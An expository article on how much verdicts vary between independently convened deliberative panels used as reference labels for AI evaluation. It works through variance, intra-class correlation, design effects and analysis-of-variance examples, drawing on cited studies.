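# Variance between deliberative panels when their verdicts serve as labels for evaluating AI models

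## Deliberative panels as a source of reference labels

A deliberative panel is a group of people who discuss a question together before they give their answer. Examples include citizens' juries and meetings where doctors agree on a diagnosis. Researchers who evaluate AI models use such panels for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a policy deserves support or whether a model's medical advice would be acceptable care. The panel's answer, called its *verdict*, becomes the *reference label* for that question, and the researchers grade the model by how well its answer matches the label. A numerical verdict, such as the average of the members' ratings, is called a *reference score*.

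Another panel might have reached a different verdict, which would have changed the label and perhaps the model's score. Reports of panels usually give the number of participants, but that number is a poor guide to how large the change might be. Estimating it requires *replications*, which are further panels recruited and run independently to judge the same question under the same protocol. The *between-panel variance* is how much their verdicts vary.

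### From discussion to label

The Deliberative Poll is a well-documented protocol for panels made up of members of the public. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and organisers have since run it more than 150 times. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random, representative sample on the issues, then send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, where they work out questions to put to competing experts and political leaders. After those sessions, they answer the original poll again. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, adds that participants are randomly assigned to the small groups and that the questionnaires are anonymous, both of which matter to anyone using the results as labels.

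Expert panels are much smaller. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that used a panel's diagnosis in place of a definitive test. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 had panels of two members and 18 had panels of three. Fifty-six of the 81 studies did not fully describe how the panel reached its decisions, so another team could not have convened the same kind of panel.

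Evaluators of AI models have adopted the medical format. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), two senior specialists read each case alone, then met and agreed on a diagnosis. The same pair then scored the diagnosis of one randomly chosen language model, so the session produced both a reference answer and a direct grade. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, relies on grades. Nineteen physicians checked the marks on the models' responses and settled disagreements by discussion and majority view. A reference answer can be reused for any later model, but a grade applies to only one response, so the panel must meet again to grade a new model.

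### Consensus, vote or average

The form of a panel's verdict depends on how its discussion ends. Members may have to agree on one answer (a *consensus verdict*), or they may vote and let the *majority* decide. Alternatively, each member may give a *private rating* after the discussion, and the mean of those ratings is the verdict.

A majority vote, a mean rating and a consensus verdict can differ even when the people and their opinions are the same. Suppose five members privately rate a model's answer 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rating above 5 counts as a vote to accept. The vote is three to two for acceptance, but the mean is 4.4, below the scale's midpoint. If one member drops from 6 to 4, the mean falls only to 4.0, but the vote becomes three to two for rejection. A consensus verdict might be anything from "reject" to "accept with reservations", depending on who gives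 way.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a case in which the same people produced two of these outputs. Montréal residents individually rated photographs of streets, discussed them in small groups with a facilitator, and then recorded one collective score. The group judgments were not simple averages of the individual ones. In several cases, the discussion had led people to reinterpret a criterion or notice something else in the picture.

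Agreement within a panel is also easy to misread. In the pilot project behind *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed eleven patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, first alone and then in a facilitated meeting that continued until they all agreed. Average agreement rose from 52 to 94 percent, but the experts' average confidence, 85 percent beforehand, did not rise. The 94 percent measures agreement among three people whose task was to agree, and does not show whether three other experts would have agreed on the same diagnoses.

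Luskin and colleagues also note that aiming for consensus builds convergence into the task, and that a collective decision gives people a reason to go along with whichever side is ahead. Deliberative Polls require neither, and they discourage shows of hands. Across 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 polls, opinion within the group narrowed in about 60 percent of cases, and the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Private ratings collected under that protocol still show most of the disagreement.

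### Variance, standard error and intra-class correlation

A small hypothetical example illustrates the basic measures. Three panels of four people discuss the same question, and each member then gives a private rating from 0 to 10.

| Panel | Members' final ratings | Verdict (mean) | Variance among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 2 |

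The *variance* of a set of numbers is roughly their average squared distance from their mean. For a sample, we divide the sum of squared distances by the count minus one, because the mean comes from the same data. Panel A's ratings lie −2, 0, 1 and 1 from their mean, so the squares add up to 6 and the variance is 6/3 = 2. The same calculation on the three panels' verdicts gives (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1, which estimates the between-panel variance. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1 point, which is the typical distance of one panel's verdict from the average of many.

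A *standard error* is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole study many times. It is 1/√3, or about 0.58, for the mean of three independent panels, and 1.0 for a single panel. An evaluator who has only panel A cannot calculate the 1.0, because that requires verdicts from more than one panel. Panel A's own ratings give a standard error of √(2/4), or about 0.71, which reflects differences among the four members but misses whatever moved them all together. Treating all twelve ratings as independent also ignores these shared influences. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering in panels increases the variance of a mean, compared with the same number of independent people.

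The *intra-class correlation* (ICC) is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here the clusters are panels and the observations are members' ratings. Even if panels had no influence on their members, the means of four people would differ by chance, with a variance of 2/4 = 0.5. The verdicts have a variance of 1, so panel membership accounts for the other 0.5. A single rating then has a total variance of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the ICC, here called the *member correlation*, is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The higher it is, the less independent information each further member adds.

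A different ICC, the *panel reliability*, treats questions as the clusters and verdicts as the observations. A high value means that another panel would give similar verdicts. Suppose three other panels judge a second question and return 1, 2 and 3. The mean verdicts on the two questions are 6 and 2, which are far apart compared with the scatter within each question, so the panel reliability is 0.88. If the panels had returned 6, 7 and 8 on the second question instead, the panel reliability would be 0.14, although they would have disagreed just as much. A benchmark that mixes easy and contested questions can therefore have a high panel reliability even though another panel could give quite different verdicts on the contested ones. An ICC is nearly useless without a statement of what the clusters are, since 0.2 and 0.88 can both describe the first three panels.

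### Question, event, group, member

Chance affects verdicts at several levels, and groups that look like replications may have much in common. The table's assumption that the three panels are independent may therefore not hold.

Members are the lowest level. Another draw from the population would have selected different people, and the same person might answer 6 one day and 7 the next. Members sit in a *group*, where they hear the same arguments from the same few people. Groups belong to an *event*, which has its own briefing materials, experts, moderators and date. The *questions* are also a selection, since a benchmark's designers could have chosen others.

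Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe online Deliberative Polls in which rooms of typically five to twelve people talk under an automated moderator. The largest, in 2022, had 6,342 participants and 2,069 small groups. That is a great many replications of the group and a single one of the event. If a paragraph in a shared briefing tilts the discussion, it tilts all the groups that read it, and more groups will not average the tilt away. For an event with *G* groups of *m* members each, the variance of the overall mean rating is

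variance between events + (variance between groups)/*G* + (variance between members)/(*G* × *m*).

If the three variances are 0.09, 0.64 and 4, and there are 50 groups of ten, the sum is 0.09 + 0.013 + 0.008, or about 0.11. Doubling the number of groups reduces it to 0.10. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the event, and that part cannot be estimated from a single event.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) evaluates language models using the opinion changes of 526 voters at America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll, as ground truth. On questions about the opposing party, the voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.33). The statistical model behind that interval accounts for variation among people and questions but has no term for small groups or for the event. Personas simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50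 points more hostile, which is far from the human result. DeepSeek V3 hardly moved, so the finding that it is too rigid depends on whether a human shift of a fifth of a point would recur at another event.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared six models with a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Of the participants who chose a side, 59.2 percent ended in favour of resuming construction. The models' simulated debates produced figures between 31 and 49 percent. The intervals account for chance in the human result by resampling 471 participants, which treats each participant as having reached an opinion alone. The largest gap, 28 points, is probably bigger than any plausible difference between two such polling events. The smallest is ten points, and to interpret it, it would help to know how much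 the results of two events can differ.

### Who was there and how it went

Two panels under the same protocol can reach different verdicts because different members were drawn (*composition variance*) or because the discussion took a different course (*process variance*). The discussion can vary with who spoke first, how the facilitator steered, and which argument somebody happened to remember.

The distinction can be defined exactly with a thought experiment in which the same group of people holds the same discussion many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. Process variance is the variance of a group's verdicts across these reruns, averaged over all the groups the protocol might have drawn. Composition variance is the variance between the groups' average verdicts. The two add up to the between-panel variance. A persuasive member who sways most discussions contributes to composition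 variance, while the chance that this member speaks first on a particular afternoon contributes to process variance. The two halves of the between-panel variance in the table, 0.5 each, do not correspond to composition and process variance, because a persuasive member also makes the rest of the panel more alike.

Ordinary replications change both the people and the discussion, so evidence on the effect of process alone is indirect. Goyal and colleagues coded what people said in 116 rooms of a 2021 event. Holding a room's starting opinion constant, a one-point increase in the average support expressed for a proposal (on a 0–2 scale) was associated with the room's mean opinion moving 1.6 points further towards it (on a 0–10 scale). The figure was 1.2 among participants who had said nothing about the proposal. What people hear therefore seems to matter, but the data are observational, and people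 whom the briefing had already won over would have both spoken and rated more favourably.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), three radiologists graded 50 knee X-rays separately, then discussed those that they had not all clearly graded as diseased or all clearly graded as disease-free. Images with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different consensus grades. The individual grades therefore did not fully determine the consensus, though the images differed and the radiologists may have had good reason to grade them differently.

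### What the label estimates

For a deliberated score, variance is the scatter around the *target value*, which is the average verdict over all the panels the protocol could have produced. For categorical verdicts, the target is the share of those panels that would return each category. In both cases, the target depends on the protocol. Recruiting patients instead of physicians changes it, as does asking for consensus instead of private ratings.

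Advocates of deliberation often take its results to show what people would think under better conditions. Stanford University describes the results of a Deliberative Poll as the conclusions the public would reach if people could become better informed and more engaged. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a similar account but cautions that participants choose among options others have fixed in advance. Luskin and colleagues posit "full-consideration" attitudes, which a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and grant that nobody ever observes them. A thousand panels with the same omission in their briefing could agree closely and still be far from such attitudes, or from the morally right answer. Replicating a panel measures how much verdicts vary around the typical one, but not whether the typical verdict is a good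 target. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use Deliberative Polls in *DeliberationBench* as a standard for judging six models' influence on people's views, but they accept that a model's influence might sometimes be better than the poll's.

We can use data to answer the narrower question of how far the label would move if the organisers convened the panel again, and whether that would change the conclusion about the model. In the table, a model that answers 5.4 beats one that answers 6.8 if panel A supplies the reference score, but loses if panel C does.

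In real data, the choice of reference labels can change a study's conclusion. Baltay and colleagues used X-rays to test whether an imperfect AI classifier helped 51 high-school students recognise arthritis. Measured against the public image repository's labels, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a statistically significant gain. Measured against the radiologists' verdicts, accuracy rose from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which was not significant, partly because the radiologists had graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate and so left fewer to count. This comparison was between a panel and an older set of labels, so it does not show how a second panel of radiologists would have judged the images. Finding that out requires two panels to judge the same cases. The study *Eustachian tube dysfunction* did this by splitting six ear specialists into two panels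 of three and giving 20 of the patients to both.

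## Counting panels instead of participants

Estimating the uncertainty of a verdict from the ratings of a single panel saves the cost of a second one, but members who have just spent an afternoon persuading each other do not give independent ratings. The textbook formula for a standard error, the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, assumes independence, meaning that knowing one member rated above the target value does not help predict whether the next member did too.

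### How discussion links members' ratings

Before anyone speaks, people randomly assigned to the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. Bliese et al. (2026) place such data at one end of a continuum, where the ICC is effectively zero and an analyst can ignore group membership.

*Adolescents show collective intelligence* (Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which adolescents in groups of three guessed the number of sweets in a jar, first alone, then jointly after a discussion, then alone again. Guesses within a group were strongly correlated after the discussion but not before it. Of the averaging rules the researchers compared, the geometric mean of the three first guesses (the cube root of their product, which is less sensitive to a single wild guess than an ordinary average is) best explained the joint answers. Each joint answer was therefore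 mostly an average of the group's first guesses. Another trio would have made different first guesses, and agreement within the first trio, however strong, doesn't show how different they would have been.

Suppose that panels of twelve people are drawn from a population whose ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Before discussion, the pan
means vary with a standard deviation of 2/√12, or 0.58. If discussion then moves every member nine-tenths of the way towards their own panel's mean, the means don't change, so the verdicts still vary by 0.58. But the standard deviation within each panel falls to 0.2, and the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.06, which understates the uncertainty of the verdict by a factor of ten.

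Discussion can also change how much verdicts vary between panels. They vary more if a forceful speaker raises one panel's verdict while another speaker lowers a second panel's. They may vary less if every panel finds the same decisive argument. In either case, an observer who sees only one panel finds the same close agreement among its members.

### Judges who all agreed

*Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging* (MacCann and Stanley, 2004) describes an extreme example from the school examinations of New South Wales. Panels of experienced teachers, usually six to nine per subject, decide the marks that separate one performance band from the next. Each teacher first estimates alone how borderline students would score on every item of the test. The sum of these estimates is that teacher's *cut score*. The teachers then see each other's results and statistics on the students' answers, discuss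 them freely, and may revise their estimates. In a final round, they read the scripts of students close to the cut and may revise again. The panel's verdict is the mean of the final cut scores.

In some courses for the state's Year 12 certificate, all the judges finished with the same cut scores. The standard deviation of those scores was zero, so the textbook formula gave a standard error of zero, implying that any other team of teachers would choose the same cut scores. MacCann and Stanley regard every standard error estimated from post-discussion scores as close to meaningless, even when the panel did not fully agree.

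They instead tried applying the formula to the first round, when the teachers had not yet conferred. To check it against how much final verdicts really varied, they used the Year 10 English and mathematics tests from 1998 to 2002. About 80,000 students took each test every year under an unchanged curriculum, so a real change in the students' ability was unlikely. They converted each year's marks to the 1998 distribution to remove differences in test difficulty, then took the standard deviation of the five yearly cut scores as the observed standard error. The table compares this error with the formula's average result, in marks out of 100.

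| Lower boundary of band | English, formula | English, observed | Mathematics, formula | Mathematics, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (highest) | 1.55 | 1.08 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 0.98 | 2.21 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 2.52 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 3.56 | 2.71 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 3.90 | 2.27 | 2.03 |

The simple formula did well for the top band, which attracts the most public attention, and for the lowest boundary in mathematics. Its predictions were too high for the upper three English bands, by more than a factor of two for Band 5. They were too low for the two lowest English boundaries and the middle three in mathematics, where the observed figure was up to 1.7 times the prediction. These five underestimates are surprising, because one might expect the later rounds to make the verdicts steadier than the first-round scores implied.

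The benchmark is itself rough because it is a standard deviation from only five values. If the yearly errors are normally distributed, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, and nine of the ten formula results fall within that range. The judges may also have known the percentages in each band from earlier years, which would link one year's verdict to the next. The comparison therefore supports the first-round formula as a guide to the order of magnitude, and MacCann and Stanley recommend it only with caution. The formula still relies on ratings from before the discussion, which contain no information about the discussion's effect. They conclude that a valid standard error would require independent teams to go through all the rounds. They thought this too expensive to do regularly, although researchers have since run replicated standard-setting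 panels.

### The design effect

If replicated panels are available, we can work out how much the members' ratings are worth. Let σ² be the variance of a single final rating and ρ the member correlation. Two members of the same panel then have a covariance of ρσ², which measures how far their ratings move together. When we add up the ratings of *m* members, the variance of the total has two parts. The ratings' own variances contribute *m*σ². Each member also pairs with *m* − 1 others, and these pairs contribute *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Dividing the total by *m* to get the mean divides its variance by *m*², so that

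variance of a panel's mean = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Since *m* independent people would give σ²/*m*, the expression in square brackets is the design effect. With *k* independent panels, the variance of the overall mean is smaller by a further factor of *k*. The *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent people who would give the same precision, is therefore

*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

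In the earlier example of three panels with four members each, ρ was 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the twelve ratings are worth 7.5 independent ones. With a total variance of 2.5, the standard error is √(2.5/7.5), or 0.58, the same as we found from the three verdicts alone. An analyst who treated the twelve ratings as independent would report 0.44.

Four panels of twelve give 48 participants, whose value depends heavily on ρ:

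| Member correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective participants | Limit with ever larger panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 31 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Planners of educational trials use values like the one in the top row. *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy* assumed a correlation of 0.05 for tutorial groups of twelve, so its 396 students counted as about 255 independent observations. But students in a tutorial group do not have to agree with each other, so a correlation assumed for them may be far too low for a panel that deliberates. The bottom row describes a consensus verdict, where all the members of each panel must agree on one answer, so 48 participants provide four observations.

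Discussion can lower the effective number of participants without making their overall mean less precise. The effective number is calculated relative to independent people whose ratings vary as much as the *final* ratings do, and discussion may have reduced that variation. In the example where members moved nine-tenths of the way to their panel's mean, ρ rises from zero to 0.89. Four such panels have an effective size of only 4.4, yet their overall mean is as precise as the mean of the same 48 people before they talked. Calculating the standard error requires both ρ and the total variance, so an effective number quoted alone can mislead in either direction.

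### Larger panels reach a ceiling

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *m* gives another way to write the effective sample size:

*k* / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*].

As panels grow, (1 − ρ)/*m* shrinks towards zero, and the effective number approaches but never exceeds *k*/ρ. With four panels and ρ = 0.6, doubling each panel from 12 to 24 members adds 48 people and raises the effective number from 6.3 to 6.5. Putting those 48 people into four new panels of 12 instead would raise it to 12.6.

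Medical researchers meet this ceiling in *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for studies that cannot recruit more clusters. The number of clusters in each arm must exceed *n*ρ, where *n* is the number of independent people each arm would need and ρ is the correlation within clusters. The paper's example is a trial to raise breastfeeding rates from 40 to 50 percent, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. If the women's outcomes were independent, 385 women per arm would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. With a correlation of 0.005 within teams, 22 women per team are enough. With a correlation of 0.07, the trial needs more than 385 × 0.07, or about 27, teams per arm, so 20 teams cannot give an 80 percent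 chance however many women each recruits. The planners could settle for detecting a rise of 12 points, but this would take 189 women per team, and the 3,780 women in each arm would provide only as much information as 267 independent women.

*A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that a trial with five clusters in each arm cannot have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation if the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079. The same limit applies to a comparison of two ways of running a discussion with five panels for each, which is closer to what an organiser might afford than the paper's larger numbers.

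### Analyses that take account of panels

Psychotherapy studies have reported some results as significant only because they counted participants instead of therapy groups. Baldwin et al. examined 33 studies of treatments delivered to groups, all from a list of empirically supported treatments. None of the studies had properly accounted for the correlation between members of the same group. After correction, between 12.4 and 68.2 percent of the significant results remained significant, and between 6 and 19 of the studies had none left, depending on the assumed strength of that correlation.

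The simplest valid analysis reduces each panel to its mean and treats the *k* means as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*k*. It has *k* − 1 *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of variance. A 95% confidence interval from four panels must therefore use the multiplier for three degrees of freedom, which is much larger than the usual 1.96.

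A *multilevel model* keeps the individual ratings. It treats each rating as the sum of the overall mean, a deviation shared by the whole panel, and a deviation for the individual member, and it estimates the variance of both deviations. When panels are the same size, it normally gives the same overall mean and standard error as the panel means do. With few panels, the estimated panel variance may be zero by chance, and the model then wrongly treats all participants as independent. For four panels of twelve with a true ρ of 0.05, this would happen in about two out of five studies.

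The software must also use suitable degrees of freedom. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* simulated trials that compared people treated in groups with people treated individually, a design similar to comparing panels with raters who work alone. Satterthwaite's method, which derives the degrees of freedom from the estimated variances, kept the false positive rate accurate. The R implementation of the Kenward–Roger method, another popular correction, was inaccurate.

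*Cluster-robust standard errors* leave the average over participants alone and change only the estimate of its uncertainty. The analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each panel, squares each panel's total, and sums the squares. If a panel's members lean the same way, their deviations add up instead of cancelling. The method requires no assumption about how members influence each other, but its justification relies on a large number of panels. With *k* equal panels, the basic version's variance estimate is on average only (*k* − 1)/*k* of the true variance. If there are four such panels with normally distributed verdicts, and the analyst also uses the multiplier 1.96, the nominal 95 percent interval will contain the target value only about 81 percent of the time. Correcting the variance estimate and taking the multiplier from the *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees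 of freedom gives the same interval as analyzing the panel means.

*Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* sets a minimum of forty clusters for analysing individuals without a small-sample correction. By that standard, 64 of 99 published trials had an increased risk of false positives. Fifty had fewer than forty clusters and reported no suitable correction, and the other 14 reported no allowance for clustering. None of the eight trials that analysed results at the cluster level had this increased risk.

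### What panel means leave out

Researchers have long criticized the use of panel means. In *Analyzing data from individuals in groups*, Hoyle, Georgesen and Webster (2001) reviewed 15 years of social psychology and found that the most common remedy for non-independence was to use the group as the unit of analysis, even in studies of how groups affect their members. They considered multilevel models superior but found no sign that anyone in that literature had used them.

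Hopkins (1982), in *The Unit of Analysis*, illustrated the point with classroom data. Three teachers used each of two teaching methods, and each teacher had 25 pupils. The test statistic, *F*, compares the difference between the methods with what chance would produce. Treating the 150 pupils as independent gave a highly significant *F* of 7.69, while using the six class means gave a non-significant 1.99. A model with terms for both teachers and pupils also gave 1.99. Hopkins's figures imply a correlation within classes of only about 0.11, but in classes of 25 this produces a design effect of 3.7.

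Hopkins took the identical results as a reason not to use class means, since the full model is equally strict about the main comparison and keeps the pupils' scores, which could answer other questions. Kenny, Mannetti and colleagues (2002) go further in *The Statistical Analysis of Data From Small Groups*, arguing that the statistical model should mirror the psychological process that generated the data. They propose a multilevel model in which group members can influence each other.

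The objection matters little if an evaluator needs only a reference score and its standard error. When panels are the same size, their means are enough to calculate both, and when panels reach a verdict by consensus, there are no individual final ratings to discard. The objection does hold if the evaluator wants to know whether doctors changed their opinions more than patients did, or whether members' initial opinions predict their final ones. Individual ratings are also useful for planning the next study, because panel means alone cannot separate the variance among members from the variance between panels.

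When panels differ in size, the multilevel model gives larger panels more weight, but how much more depends on ρ. A panel of twelve gets 1.9 times the weight of a panel of five if ρ is 0.05, and 1.07 times if ρ is 0.6. A plain average over participants would give it 2.4 times the weight in both cases. Treating panels equally is therefore close to optimal when ρ is high.

Hopkins also notes that *pooling* can recover statistical power. If a test finds no variation between groups beyond what their members explain, the analyst may drop the groups from the model. In a study of pocket calculators with three instructors and 90 students, *F* was 17.27, just below the threshold of 18.5, which was so high because the test had only two degrees of freedom. After pooling, *F* was 15.08 and easily significant. Hopkins allows pooling only if the test for group variation has good power, and suggests raising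 that test's significance level to 0.20 or 0.25.

That safeguard is weak with only a handful of panels. Again with four panels of twelve and a true ρ of 0.05, a test at the usual 5 percent level would detect the variation between panels in fewer than one study in five, and even a test at the 25 percent level would miss it more than half the time. Pooling after a miss would make the standard error about 20 percent too small. Discussion itself is a good reason to expect panels to differ, so an evaluator should keep them in the analysis whatever the test shows.

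### Groups that share a facilitator, a briefing or an event

The panels discussed so far have been independent of each other, but if panels have something in common, the right unit may be larger than a single panel. Hopkins quotes the statistician Sidney Addelman, who defined an experimental unit as whatever the researcher assigns to a treatment independently of everything else. A similar rule for reference labels is to list what a replication would replace, such as the members, the facilitator and the briefing, and then count how many complete, independent sets of these the data contain.

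Suppose ten groups discuss a question, each with its own facilitator, and all read the same briefing. If the briefing is a fixed part of the protocol, so that every replication would use it, there are ten units, and the standard error describes how verdicts vary among groups that read this text. If the evaluator wants to know what would happen if another team had written the briefing, there is only one unit, and the data cannot provide a standard error. Now suppose two facilitators ran five groups each, and a replication would hire new facilitators. There are then two units. A multilevel model with a term for facilitators can use all ten verdicts, but it still has to estimate the differences between facilitators from two people.

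Psychotherapy researchers face the same problem when one therapist treats many patients. Crits-Christoph and Mintz (1991), in *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies*, argue that the analysis should treat therapists as a sample from a wider population, and report that the great majority of investigators had not done so. A kindergarten study in Hopkins's paper shows how much this choice can matter. Twelve teachers, six for each of two methods, each taught a morning class and an afternoon class. *F* for the difference between methods was 0.64 when the analysis treated the teachers as a sample of teachers in general, but 9.58, which is highly significant, when it treated those twelve as the only teachers of interest. The larger figure supports a conclusion only about those twelve teachers. Similarly, a standard error from ten groups under one facilitator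 applies only to that facilitator's groups.

A different design can sometimes remove the difficulty. Every teacher in the kindergarten study taught both mornings and afternoons, so differences between teachers did not obscure the comparison, and the study detected a difference between the two times of day. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, state that analysts must account for a cluster when both the outcomes and the treatment assignments are correlated within it. To compare consensus verdicts with private ratings, each facilitator should therefore run equal numbers of both kinds of panel, so that a general tendency to steer groups upwards cancels out. This design does not remove that tendency from a reference score, because the facilitator's influence goes directly into the average.

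A similar issue arises when one group discusses several questions. Goyal and colleagues analysed rooms instead of participants when they related voiced support to opinion change, but their 460 observations were pairs of a room and a proposal from only 116 rooms, each of which discussed three or five proposals. The standard errors allow for unequal variances but not for correlation among proposals in the same room, and the researchers acknowledge that a room's mix of personalities could bias the results. Correlation within rooms would increase the standard errors by at most a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which would happen if five proposals carried only as much information as one. The estimated shift of 1.19 points among people who had not spoken about a proposal would then have a standard error of about 0.54 instead of 0.24, and would still be distinguishable from zero. This bound ignores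 correlation between rooms, which could arise because participants attended two sessions and so helped to form the opinion of two rooms.

### When members differ more than strangers do

The member correlation can also be negative. *Basic Definitions and Overview*, a chapter on data from pairs of people, also counts scores as non-independent when they differ from each other more than chance would make them. This can happen in panels when organisers give each one the same mix of ages and political views. Each panel then contains most of the population's disagreement, and the panels' means are closer together than those of random groups. With twelve members and ρ = −0.05, the design effect is 0.45, and 48 participants are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. The correlation cannot fall below −1/(*m* − 1), which is −0.09 for panels of twelve, because a lower value would make the variance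 of the panel means negative.

A negative estimate may also be a sign that something made the panels more alike than chance would. On a second outcome in Hopkins's teaching study, the class means were so similar that the correlation works out at about −0.04, and an analysis of the means gave an *F* of 40.8 for the difference between methods. Hopkins suspected that the teachers had planned lessons together or exchanged materials, or that someone had deliberately balanced the classes. An analyst who saw only the class means would have had no reason to suspect any of this. Balanced recruitment would be a legitimate reason for panels to agree, provided that a replication would use it too, but panels that had shared information with each other would not be independent replications.

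With few panels, a slightly negative estimate of ρ is often due to chance. If the recruitment method doesn't explain it, the evaluator should check whether the panels had any contact with each other, and can set ρ to zero, which gives a larger standard error than the negative value would.

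## Estimating variance between panels from few replications

To judge how far another panel's verdict might differ from the one they already have, evaluators must estimate the variance between panels, usually from only a few panels. What they can learn from those panels depends on which questions each panel judged.

### The parts of a verdict

Suppose several panels score a model's answers to several questions. A simple statistical model splits each score into four parts:

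verdict = overall mean + question effect + panel effect + remainder.

The *question effect* is the difference between the average verdict that all possible panels would give on that question and the overall mean. The *panel effect* is the panel's general leniency, which raises or lowers all its verdicts by the same amount. The *remainder* combines interaction between panel and question, as when a panel with two nurses is strict only about medication advice, with process noise from chance events in a particular discussion. If the effects are independent, each has its own variance, called the question variance, the leniency variance and the remainder variance. The between-panel variance on a single question is the sum of the leniency and remainder variances.

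In a *crossed design*, the same panels judge every question, so a lenient panel can be identified by its high average. In a *nested design*, each question gets its own panels. If the two panels that judged question 7 give it scores of 8 and 5, an evaluator can't tell whether the first panel is lenient in general or only liked that answer. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, describes these two sources of variance as completely confounded in nested data, which yield only their sum. An evaluator needs only that sum to estimate the uncertainty of one question's label. But an evaluator who has run a crossed study can also add the two variances to predict how a nested study would turn out, which can't be done in reverse.

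Neither design separates interaction from process noise, because that would require the same panel to judge the same question again without remembering the first discussion. Leniency also does not correspond exactly to composition variance. If a bad-tempered opening discussion makes a panel harsh for the whole afternoon, a crossed analysis includes the harshness in its estimate of the panel's leniency, although the same people might have been less harsh on another day.

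### A worked analysis of variance

Three panels each judge the same 20 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. An *analysis of variance* reduces the 60 verdicts to three *mean squares*, each of which estimates a known combination of the variances.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates | Variance obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 19 | 9.0 | remainder + 3 × question variance | (9.0 − 1.5)/3 = 2.5 |
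| Panels | 2 | 12.0 | remainder + 20 × leniency variance | (12.0 − 1.5)/20 = 0.525 |
| Remainder | 38 | 1.5 | remainder | 1.5 |

The subtractions are easier to follow in terms of averages. The mean square for panels is 20 times the variance of the three panels' averages, so that variance is 12.0/20 = 0.6. Even if the panels were equally lenient, their averages would have a variance of 1.5/20 = 0.075, because each includes the average of 20 remainders. Subtracting that leaves 0.525 for the panels. Similarly, the 20 question averages have a variance of 3.0. Averaging only three remainders per question accounts for 1.5/3 = 0.5 of this, which leaves 2.5 for the questions.

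On any one question, then, verdicts vary between panels with a variance of 0.525 + 1.5 = 2.025, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The panel reliability is the question variance as a share of the total:

2.5 / (2.5 + 0.525 + 1.5) = 0.55.

Using the mean of three panels' verdicts as the reference score divides the leniency and remainder variances by three, which raises the reliability to 2.5/(2.5 + 0.675) = 0.79.

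The same arithmetic also produces the member correlation. In lecture notes on group data, Gonzalez, in *Analysis of Dyad and Group Data*, gives the usual formula for an ICC when the clusters all have *k* observations, where MSB is the mean square between clusters and MSW the mean square within them:

(MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW].

He applies it both to people who have influenced each other and to judges who rate the same videotapes. High panel reliability is desirable, but high member correlation makes additional members less informative. At a correlation of 0.9, a panel of twelve provides little more information than one person. Discussion can raise the member correlation to 1 by making everyone in each room agree. This leaves the panel reliability unchanged if each room agrees on the average of its members' first opinions.

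### Absolute agreement and consistency

The reliability of 0.55 measures *absolute agreement*, which counts leniency as error. Leaving leniency out gives a measure of *consistency*, which is 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5) = 0.63 for a single panel and 0.83 for the mean of three panels.

In an example from Gonzalez's notes, there are five pairs of people. One partner in each pair scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 respectively, and the other always scores one point more. If these were two panels judging five questions, they would be perfectly consistent, with a coefficient of 1, but their absolute agreement would be 0.83, because the constant one-point gap adds a leniency variance of 0.5 to the question variance of 2.5.

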